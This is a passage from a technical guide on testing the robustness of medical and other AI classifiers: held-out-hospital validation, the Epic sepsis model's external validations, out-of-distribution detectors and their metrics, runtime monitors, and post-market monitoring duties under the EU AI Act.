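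Data from other places is expensive, so it would be convenient if corruption tests predicted the results. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked this with 204 models and 213 test conditions. Their measure allows for ordinary accuracy, as the relative version of the ImageNet-C score does:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from standard models that do equally well on normal data

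If standard models that score 90% on normal photographs typically score 79% on the rebuilt test set, a model that scores 90% on the photographs and 82% on the rebuilt set has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet. The correlation was 0.24, and for deliberate attacks it was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than average robustness across all corruptions did, but models trained on blur weren't noticeably more robust on the rebuilt ImageNet.

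These models were all photograph classifiers from 2020 or earlier, so the exact correlation may not hold for X-rays. Still, the results are fairly strong evidence that a provider can't use a good score on noisy images in place of a test on data from another hospital.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. On the rebuilt ImageNet, it reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, are trained on far larger and more varied data, so the gaps from 2020 probably don't predict well how they perform on ordinary photographs. Their results are also harder to interpret because, as with corruptions, their training data may already have included the kind of picture that the test treats as new. Most hospitals'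 X-rays are private, so a foundation model's success with web photographs is weak evidence of how it will perform on those X-rays.

### Holding out whole hospitals

To find out how well a tool works at new hospitals, a provider has to keep some hospitals out of its training data. If it sets aside a random tenth of its images for testing, every hospital ends up in both the training and test data. The test then measures how well the tool works on new patients at familiar hospitals. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 describes several ways to split data for cross-validation, in which engineers repeatedly train on one part of the data and test on the rest. These methods divide the data by individual items or keep the proportions of each class equal, but none keeps all the data from one site together. Engineers could easily adapt them to leave out one hospital at a time.

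The provider should choose test data that match the claim. For a claim about performance next year, it should train on older images and test on the most recent ones. Testing on recent images also helps when a foundation model's training data are secret, because the model can't have learned from images that didn't exist when it was trained. For a claim about groups of patients, the provider should measure performance separately for each group.

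Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets with splits of this kind. The table shows results for five of them, in per cent:

| Task | Harder test | Comparison result | Result on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
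| Finding ears of wheat in photographs | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in performance, so these aren't typical results. They also tried several shifts that did little damage, including some changes of time and product category in online reviews. The models are from 2020 or earlier, but the tumour result is still a good reason to test at more than one hospital. That result also had a standard deviation of more than six points when they retrained the same kind of model, so a provider should test the exact version it sells.

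The held-out hospital must also stay out of tuning. Engineers choose many settings by trying them out, and if they choose the ones that do best at the held-out hospital, the tool has partly adapted to it. Koh and colleagues made these choices on a separate set of shifted data. In their wildlife data, the training, tuning and test photographs came from three separate groups of cameras. The X-ray tool therefore needs at least three groups of hospitals. If the provider changes the tool after seeing the test result, it needs another hospital for the next test.

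The provider then compares the result with the one from its own hospitals. The comparison measures the drop in performance but doesn't identify its cause, because the new hospital's cases may be harder. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, which makes the ears harder to tell apart whatever data the model was trained on. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on data from the new regions and tested it there. If that model does well, the original model's drop comes from the shift rather than from harder images.

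Sometimes distribution shift isn't the cause of a performance gap. Researchers using New York police data on street stops found large differences in model performance between racial groups, but training on the worst-off groups didn't reduce them. They suspected that biased policing had made the records for those groups noisier. A provider with the same result would have to look at its labels or inputs, since more training data of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

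Finally, the provider reports accuracy for the worst group as well as the average. The comment filter was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56% of the time for one group. It also helps to test shifts together when they will occur together. In the satellite data, the differences between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years, so a provider that tested new regions and new years separately would have missed them.

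### Forty-two of fifty

The provider of the X-ray tool has kept one hospital's images out of all training and tuning. The tool flags 42 of the 50 collapsed lungs in those images, a sensitivity of 84%. This is eight percentage points below the 92% in the provider's own test and four below the 88% floor.

Under the rule in DIS 24029-3, the tool fails because the measured drop is larger than the four points the provider had allowed. But 50 cases are too few to show whether it meets the floor. By Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so the tool might miss more than a quarter of collapsed lungs at this hospital or do as well there as anywhere else.

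The provider could have calculated this before collecting any images. With 50 cases, the whole interval lies above 88% only if the tool flags at least 49 of them, and below 88% only if it flags 39 or fewer. Any result from 40 to 48 is inconclusive. With 260 cases, a measured sensitivity of 92% would be clearly above the 88% floor, and one of 84% would be clearly below it. If one image in ten shows a collapsed lung, the hospital would have to supply about 2,600 images to provide 260 cases.

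Collecting 260 cases in total from five hospitals would be easier. It would give a fairly precise average across the five, but only about 50 cases for estimating results at each one. If the provider wants to predict results at a sixth hospital, the number of hospitals matters as much as the number of cases, because patients at the same hospital share its equipment and staff.

The worst hospital's result may be low only by chance. If the tool's true sensitivity were 92% everywhere and ten hospitals each supplied 50 cases, there would still be about a 36% chance that measured sensitivity would be 84% or less in at least one of them. The provider should therefore decide in advance which hospitals it will compare, and publish the interval for each one. A bad result at one hospital is a reason to collect more cases there before concluding that the tool performs worse.

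For now, the provider can report that the tool flagged 42 of 50 cases at a new hospital, and that it hasn't yet shown the tool meets the floor there. The provider shouldn't leave the hospital out of the report on the grounds that the sample was small, because it probably wouldn't have done so if the tool had flagged 49.

### German and Austrian German

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 distinguishes in-domain robustness from out-of-distribution robustness, using the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness covers difficult or rare conditions within that domain, such as distant voices, a cheap microphone or technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-distribution robustness covers speech outside the domain, such as Austrian German, which has some different words and pronunciations. A provider can test this without promising to support Austrian German, and users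 learn what to expect if they try it. The provider could also test Swiss German, or try to cover every variety spoken outside Germany.

The draft describes two kinds of contrast data for such tests. *Instance-level* data are pairs that differ only in the condition of interest, such as the same sentence with and without background noise. *Set-level* data are two separate collections, one from normal conditions and one from changed conditions, which can differ in size and source. In both cases, the normal data must represent the intended domain.

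Pairs isolate a cause much better, but for natural shifts they are often impossible to get. Nobody should X-ray a patient twice just to compare two scanners. Two sets of images from different hospitals are easier to collect, but the draft also requires that the main difference between them be the one under test, and two hospitals usually differ in patients, scanners and diagnostic habits. A provider that wants to know whether the scanner affects the tool's performance could compare two scanners within one hospital, using patients of similar age and illness. If it only wants to know how well the tool performs at the new hospital, it doesn't need to separate these differences.

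The draft's terms are less clear than its example. It first describes out-of-distribution robustness as behaviour outside the domain's limits, then extends the term to data within those limits that occur in different proportions, as with the mix of male and female speakers. It defines "distribution-shift robustness" under the heading of in-domain robustness. Its rule for performance drops compares "in-domain" with "out-of-domain" data, although the preceding examples include sensor noise and lighting changes, which can easily occur within a domain. It also combines the concepts of distribution and domain in the phrase "input data distribution domain".

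Research papers use "domain" in still other ways, so they do little to clarify the term. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution together with a rule that gives the correct answers, while in Koh and colleagues' work it can be a single hospital or camera. It is safer to ask separately whether an input is within the written limits and whether it resembles the test data.

| | Like the test data | Unlike the test data |
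|---|---|---|
| **Inside the stated domain** | An adult's frontal image from scanner A | Images from a hospital that has only scanner C |
| **Outside the stated domain** | A frontal image of a tall 17-year-old from scanner A | A side view of a small child |

What a bad result means depends on whether the test data were inside the provider's stated limits. If the tool does badly on side views, the provider has useful information for its instructions, but the result doesn't contradict its claim, which never covered side views. If the tool does badly at a hospital that has only scanner C, which the claim does cover, the result is evidence against the claim. A provider that files both results under "out-of-distribution robustness" could make a failure inside its own domain look like a poor result on an optional extra test. The final standard could prevent this by requiring providers to state,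 for each test, whether the data were inside the limits.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

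In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. The model's AUC was 0.63. At standard alert settings, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right, according to research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

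The developer and the hospital were partly measuring different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. This is a form of concept shift, since the same patient record can have a different correct answer under each definition. A hospital that read only the developer's AUC couldn't have known that it was based on a definition of sepsis its doctors wouldn't use.

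Results elsewhere varied widely. The meta-analysis found a pooled AUC of 0.65, but estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier validations. An average of results this far apart is of little use to any particular hospital.

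Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, starting when each system switched to it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
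| Score needed to catch 60% of analysed cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital that copied its alert threshold from another could catch a very different share of cases, because the score that catches 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Different rates of sepsis can't fully explain this. If only those rates differed (pure label shift), the specificity at a given sensitivity would be the same everywhere, but it ranged from 83% to 96%. The model probably works better for patients who arrive with sepsis than for those who develop it during a long, complicated stay, who are more common at large specialist hospitals.

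The figures also depend on what the researchers counted. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 per visit, but 0.76 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay. On Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. That could make the model look more accurate than it was, although the rate of sepsis didn't rise after the switch.

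The study didn't test how well the second version works at a new hospital without fine-tuning, because every site had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model locally. A provider that sells a system to be fine-tuned at each hospital is making a claim about the fine-tuning procedure, which it can also test. It would fine-tune the system on a held-out hospital's older records, measure its performance on newer ones, and repeat this at enough hospitals to see how much the results vary.

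## Detecting inputs outside the stated domain

A tool that can answer only "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" will give one of those answers for an X-ray of a knee. Hospitals that send images to such a tool automatically will sometimes send X-rays of knees or children, or side views. The provider can therefore add a *monitor*, software that checks each input or output while the system runs and can withhold the result or pass the case to a person.

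### Outside the limits, unusual or wrong

A monitor can check whether an input is outside the written limits, whether it is statistically unlike the training data, or whether the output is likely to be wrong. Researchers have often called all of this "out-of-distribution detection". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which tests monitors on a network that finds runways in aerial images, treats them as separate tasks. The answers can differ for a single X-ray:

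| Image | Outside the limits? | Unlike the training data? | Output likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall 17-year-old, frontal view, scanner A | Yes | No | No |
| Adult with metal rods in the spine | No | Yes | No |
| Adult with a very thin rim of escaped air | No | No | Yes |
| Small child, side view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on the patient's age would block the 17-year-old's image, although the tool would probably handle it well. A detector of unusual images would let through both that image and the one with the thin rim of air, which the tool is likely to miss.

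Training data can include many inputs from outside the stated domain. In the runway study, only 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the domain the researchers had specified, so they removed the rest before training. Otherwise, a detector of unusual images would have learned to accept many images from outside the domain.

"Unlike the training data" is also hard to define. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, calls a distribution out of distribution if almost all of it lies where normal data almost never occur. A photograph of a car clearly qualifies if the classifier was trained only on animals. It is less clear whether damaged images qualify. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), brightening ordinary photographs in three steps reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, 55% and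 then 38%, but these figures don't show when the photographs stop being normal.

Researchers also disagree about what a system should do with such images. Zhang and colleagues want it to classify a blurry dog as a dog. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in the medical benchmark *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that where training data are scarce, detecting such images may be more useful than trying to make the classifier robust to them. A provider can settle this for its own product by writing a limit on blur into the stated domain.

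### What each method can see

The simplest monitors are rules, such as the X-ray tool's checks on age, view and scanner model. They can only check what someone has recorded. When the runway researchers added fog and noise to their images, the recorded position and angle of the aircraft stayed the same, so a rule based on those records could not detect the fog or noise.

Checks on input quality fill part of this gap. The runway team measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and quantity of edges, and flagged the image if any measurement was at the extremes of the training data. Records with fixed fields allow similar checks. In AESIA's employee-promotion example, the system lists employees whose records contain less information than average, so that staff can complete them.

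Other monitors flag an input when the classifier's *confidence*, the highest probability it assigns to any answer, is low. The classifier calculates these probabilities from its raw outputs, but they depend only on the differences between those outputs. With two possible answers, outputs of 10 and 2 give the first answer a probability of 99.97%, and so do outputs of 1 and −7. The *energy score* also reflects the outputs' overall size. It is based on the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is about 10 in the first case and about 1 in the second. A low value of this logarithm suggests that there is little evidence for either answer.

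Both scores fail if the classifier responds strongly to a kind of input that was not in its training data. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled an instrument from those videos a "grasper", whether correctly or not, its average confidence was 79%. When it gave the same label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs, which were not in its training data, its average confidence was 94%.

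Distance methods look inside the network, at the *features*, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, write as

*d*(*x*, *c*) = (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features for image *x*, μ_c is the average list for training images of class *c*, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together. The monitor calculates the image's distance to every class and flags the image if the smallest distance is large. Σ matters because each feature can be normal while the combination is unusual. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each ordinary, but few people have both. Density methods similarly flag images that fall where training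 images are sparse.

These methods miss changes in anything the network has learned to ignore. In the surgical videos, moderate smoke was hard to detect, probably because it often covered only the background and the network had learned to focus on instruments.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for a collapsed lung, their disagreement is a warning. Monte Carlo dropout, which ISO/IEC includes in DIS 24029-3, is a substitute that requires less computation. It runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

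*Conformal* methods control the rate of false alarms for any of these scores. Suppose the provider sets aside 999 normal images and scores each for oddness. It then flags a new image if fewer than 50 of the 999 are at least as odd. A new normal image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 oddest. This holds only if new normal images come from the same distribution as the 999. At a hospital that has only scanner C, the false-alarm rate could be quite different. The method also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of children's images, because that depends on the score.

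Another conformal method returns every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. If both "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung" remain, the tool can leave the decision to the radiologist.

### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers compare detectors by testing them on a mix of normal inputs and known outliers. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), called AUC in the sepsis studies, is the probability that a detector gives a random outlier a more suspicious score than a random normal input. An AUROC below 50% is worse than guessing and means that the detector tends to score outliers as less suspicious than normal inputs.

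The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital will use only one. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR@95, is the share of normal inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the outliers. This definition follows Zhang and colleagues, who treat outliers as the positive class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) instead treats normal images as the positive class, and reports the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to keep 95% of normal images.

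Papers use FPR@95 for two different measures, so a provider that quotes it should explain which it means. One is the share of normal images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. The other is the share of outliers missed when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. The second is easier to apply in a product because the provider can set the threshold with normal images alone, whereas the first requires knowing which outliers will arrive.

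### Near and far outliers

Benchmarks separate *near* outliers, which resemble normal inputs, from *far* ones. In OpenOOD, for a classifier trained on ten kinds of object, near outliers are photographs of other objects, and far outliers include handwritten digits and textures. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped outliers by how hard they were to detect, so near outliers are harder to detect partly by definition. No method was best on every data set.

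Detectors can perform much worse on near outliers than on far ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector that compares images with text. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 96.7% for textures and 84.2% for NINCO, a set of near outliers. Its FPR@95 was 18% for textures and 61% for NINCO.

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells, surgical instruments and Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the AUROC for five of them, in per cent. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features depart from the main patterns in the training data.

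| Detector | Cells, near | Cells, far | Instruments, near | Instruments, far | Brain scans, near | Brain scans, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 55.9 | 80.9 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 53.5 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 84.5 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 69.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 90.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

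On near outliers, the methods based on confidence and energy performed about as well as guessing, or worse. Feature-based methods did much better on brain scans, but none of the five methods did well on near outliers among the cells. On the surgical task, all five did worse on the far outliers, which came from eye surgery and bowel examinations, than on the near ones. The classifier was often very confident that the bowel images showed no instrument, which may well have been correct.

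Good results on one benchmark often don't carry over to another. One detector combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, using weights learned from examples of outliers. It had the best average score on near medical outliers, 96%, but Krumpl and colleagues found that it scored only 54% on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that it mainly detected differences in scanners and staining, and it struggled with a different type of cell from the same scanner.

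One study compared 23 methods on natural, medical and industrial images. The industrial images came from *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images made for detection research. On average, confidence scored 70.8%, energy scored 64.1%, and a new method that combines features from early and late layers and needs no outliers for setup scored 93.9%. On the wheat images, energy scored 26% and the Mahalanobis distance scored 99%, so a provider that chose a detector by popularity could do far worse than chance.

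Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images that show something outside its thousand classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. They set the threshold to keep 95% of normal images and chose the best of 21 detectors for each test. With this setup, a strong classifier accepted 1.2% of outliers in a set of plant photographs, 16.9% in NINCO and 65% in the new set.

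Models that compare images with text did better when they also had a list of things to reject. The best model accepted 51% of the outliers when the list contained AI-generated close relatives of each class, and 6% when it contained the outliers' correct names. Nobody can know all of those names in advance, but a provider knows some of them. The X-ray tool's provider can list children, side views and knees, and build a check for each.

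Even near outliers may be too easy a test. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes "adjacent" outliers, which share as many features as possible with normal inputs. An example is the same face with a different expression. The paper argues that the usual benchmarks don't give enough assurance of safety where such overlap is possible. If the X-ray tool's domain excludes patients who have had lung surgery, an adult's X-ray taken after such surgery could be an adjacent outlier.

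### Text and language models

These benchmarks all use images. For text, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study of the LLaMA language models in which further training on normal examples could improve the detection of outliers. It also describes a score that compares a language model before and after it is fine-tuned for a task. In logarithms, the comparison is

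score = log *p*_tuned(text) − log *p*_original(text)

where *p* is the probability that each model gives to the text. Suppose the provider of the CV ranker fine-tunes a model on German applications for accounting jobs. Such applications should then become more probable, while a nurse's CV should gain less and get a lower score. The comparison helps because the original model also gives high probabilities to short texts and common phrases, whatever their subject, and the subtraction removes much of that effect.

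A provider can calculate this score only if it can get probabilities from both models, which may not be possible if it rents a commercial model. The training data of large language models are also vast and often secret, so it can be unclear which inputs are unlike them. The stated domain is then a more useful reference. Besides its rules on language and file type, the CV ranker's provider could train a small classifier to recognise applications for jobs on which it has not tested the ranker. It would have to test that classifier on near outliers too, such as a nurse's application to run a hospital's accounts department.

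### How many alarms are right

A detector can have excellent benchmark results and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital sends the X-ray tool 10,000 images, of which 1% are out of domain. The detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

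Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct, and the detector misses five out-of-domain images. The share of correct alarms would rise to 68% if 10% of the images were out of domain, and fall below 2% if only 0.1% were.

This detector has an FPR@95 of 5% by either definition, which is much better than most results for near outliers. If the outliers were as hard to detect as those of Rozumnyi and colleagues, a detector with the same false alarm rate would catch 35 of the 100 outliers, and about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

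False alarms can also harm patients. If one in ten of the 495 wrongly flagged images shows a collapsed lung, the tool would have given an early warning for about 46 of the roughly 50 patients affected. If the monitor withholds the tool's results, these patients wait in the normal queue. For statistical alarms, it therefore seems better to show the tool's answer with a warning than to suppress it.

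Rules can reduce the number of missed cases with little downside. If the records for 80 of the 100 out-of-domain images show an age, view or scanner outside the domain, rules can stop all 80 without a false alarm, provided the records are correct. If the detector then catches 95% of the other 20, the hospital misses one case instead of five. The detector still raises 495 false alarms, though, so only 19 of its 514 alarms are now correct. The provider may therefore want to raise the detector's threshold, or drop the detector if missing the remaining 20 cases would do little harm.

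### Limits on what a detector can learn

Better algorithms can't remove all of these errors. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended 2022 work on when detection is learnable. Roughly, a task is learnable if some method, given enough training data, gets close to the best possible detector with high probability. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet, and proved that detection is not learnable in several settings.

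Normal images alone are not enough to determine the best rule for detecting outliers. Suppose a detector measures only the brightness of an image, and almost all normal images have a brightness between 40 and 60. If the outliers are slightly brighter, with some overlap, the best rule might be to flag everything above 57. If they are slightly darker, it might be to flag everything below 43. A detector trained only on normal images must use the same rule in both cases because its training data is the same, and adding more normal images would not help. Flagging both ends would catch the outliers in either case, but with more false alarms than necessary.

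Detection can still work despite these theorems. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Knee images, for instance, are easy to distinguish from chest images. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" definition of learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. However, a provider still can't use this finding to work out how many images its own detector needs.

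The theory rules out a general promise to detect "anything unusual", but a provider can make a narrower claim about the kinds of outlier it has tested. Some shifts, such as the one at the hospital that has only scanner C, leave nothing unusual in any single input, so a provider can detect them only by monitoring across many inputs.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it prevents

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it stops, rather than by how well it detects outliers. They calculated how a perfect detector, which rejects every outlier and accepts every normal input, would perform with two networks and 27 sets of outliers. When the outliers belonged to classes that the network did not know, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the network also made mistakes on normal inputs. For damaged images and deliberate attacks,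 the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The perfect detector would do even worse for the X-ray tool, because outliers are so rare. The tool made errors on 9.8% of the provider's test images. At that rate, it would make about 970 errors on the 9,900 images inside the domain. Even if the tool were also wrong about all 100 outliers, the detector would prevent only 100 of 1,070 errors, or 9%.

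Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the goal is to catch outliers or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the rankings for the two goals differed. They also found that a feature-based monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75% when it learned what was normal only from training images that the network had classified correctly.

The runway study reports errors prevented and correct answers lost. Without a monitor, the network made a mistake on about 20% of ordinary test images. These percentages follow from its results:

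| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20.2 |
| Rules for the domain | 20.5 | 22 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 19.1 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Features inside the network | 10.6 | 38 | 18.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 24 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors stopped about half of the errors but rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped 41% of the errors, so the remaining images had only a slightly lower error rate than the full set. The rules were hardly better than chance at finding errors, while the feature-based monitor was considerably more selective.

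The results were very different for damaged images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The feature-based monitor caught only 6% of these errors, probably because the noise had disturbed the features too. The check on image properties rejected every image. But it was too cautious, since it also rejected nearly every image with mild noise, although the network handled 68% of those correctly.

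This is one good reason to keep checks that don't depend on the network. Another is that a provider can count prevented errors only on inputs for which it has correct answers, and it usually has few or none from outside the domain. If it has tested neither the tool nor the error monitor on children, the absence of an alert is no evidence that the tool works on a child. The rule that stops the 17-year-old's image enforces the limits of what the provider has tested, whether or not the tool would fail on that image. It keeps the hospital from applying the stated sensitivity of 92% to a patient outside the group for which it was measured.

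Rules also take little compute, and an assessor can verify them without understanding the network. It therefore seems fair to judge a rule by whether it reliably enforces the written limits, and a statistical monitor by how many errors it prevents and how many correct answers it withholds.

### Interrupting operation and handing over

Recital 75 of the AI Act suggests fail-safe plans for "certain anomalies" and for operation outside predetermined boundaries. Rules based on a stated domain are well suited to detecting operation outside those boundaries, since the provider writes the limits beforehand, while statistical detectors fit better under "anomalies".

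AESIA's guide goes further and says a high-risk system should detect when it is operating outside the domain set by its intended purpose. It also recommends that the system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. It leaves the provider to decide what counts as an interruption.

If the X-ray tool receives a child's image, it should stop assessing that image but keep assessing others. Shutting down the whole tool would deprive every other patient of the early warning. A complete shutdown makes more sense if a fault affects every image, such as a software update that scrambles the files.

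The tool also has to show when the monitor has withheld a result. The screen should display "not assessed" and the reason. Otherwise, a radiologist who sees no flag on the image will assume that the tool found no collapsed lung, and could mistake a sick child for a healthy one.

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 allows organisational measures as a route to robustness. If a system detects certain circumstances and hands control to an operator, the assessment can measure how well it detects them. This is sensible because a system can be safe without handling every input itself. However, the draft describes detection as the ability to flag inputs "completely out of" the expected distribution, which sounds like the easy case of far outliers. A provider that relies on handover should also test near outliers.

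A conformity standard also needs to test how the tool hands difficult cases to a person. The tool can detect a difficult image at night, when no radiologist is free to review it. Operators who find that five alarms in six are false may start to ignore them. Handing over every hard case also raises the tool's measured accuracy on the rest, just as narrowing the domain does, so the provider should publish the share of cases handed over.

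### What to report about a detector

The provider should first state which of the three questions it is using the monitor to answer. The claim "the system detects out-of-distribution inputs" could describe a rule that checks a patient's age or a measure of distance between the network's internal representations, and the two have different weaknesses.

The provider should list the outliers it tested and report results for each kind separately, because an average over knee images, side views and 17-year-olds mostly reflects how many knee images it included. The test outliers must differ from any it used to choose the detector or set the threshold. The provider should also report the number of images, because a detector that catches all 30 children in a test could still miss nearly one in ten children in use.

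AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a hospital needs to know what share of outliers the detector catches and what share of normal inputs it flags at the threshold the product uses, broken down by scanner and patient group. If the detector flags 3% of images from patients under 60 and 15% from those over 80, older patients lose the early warning far more often, even though they are inside the stated domain.

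The provider can use these two rates to calculate the expected number of alarms per 10,000 images. Because it won't know the share of outliers at each hospital, it can do this for several plausible shares, and each hospital can then substitute its own. For a statistical monitor, the provider should also report the error rates among accepted and rejected cases, and compare them with the error rates from rejecting the same number of cases at random.

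The documentation should explain what the system does after an alarm, who takes over and how quickly. It should also state which version of the model the provider used to test the monitor. Retraining the X-ray tool changes its features, so a distance threshold that worked for the old version may flag half the images or none of them with the new one.

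## Responding when data in use drift from the test data

The X-ray tool's 92% sensitivity was measured on 4,000 images that the provider collected before the sale. The software can stay the same for years while hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients or change what they count as a collapsed lung. Checks on single images often miss this kind of drift, because each image can be ordinary while the mix changes. Someone has to monitor the images as a group, work out whether a change matters, and correct the tool if it does.

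### Who watches and who corrects

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to run a *post-market monitoring* system that collects and analyses data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can judge whether the product still meets the Act's requirements, including robustness. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before the sale.

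Some of the data come from logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help the provider and the deployer with their monitoring. The Act doesn't list what the X-ray tool should record, but the date, scanner model, patient's age, software version and the tool's score would be a reasonable minimum. Whoever controls the logs must generally keep them for at least six months. Drift can take longer than that to develop, so the provider should keep monthly totals for much longer.

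Article 26 requires a hospital that deploys the tool to monitor it as the instructions for use describe and to inform the provider where relevant. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

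Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system no longer conforms to the Act must immediately bring it back into conformity, or withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform deployers and, if the system presents a risk, investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

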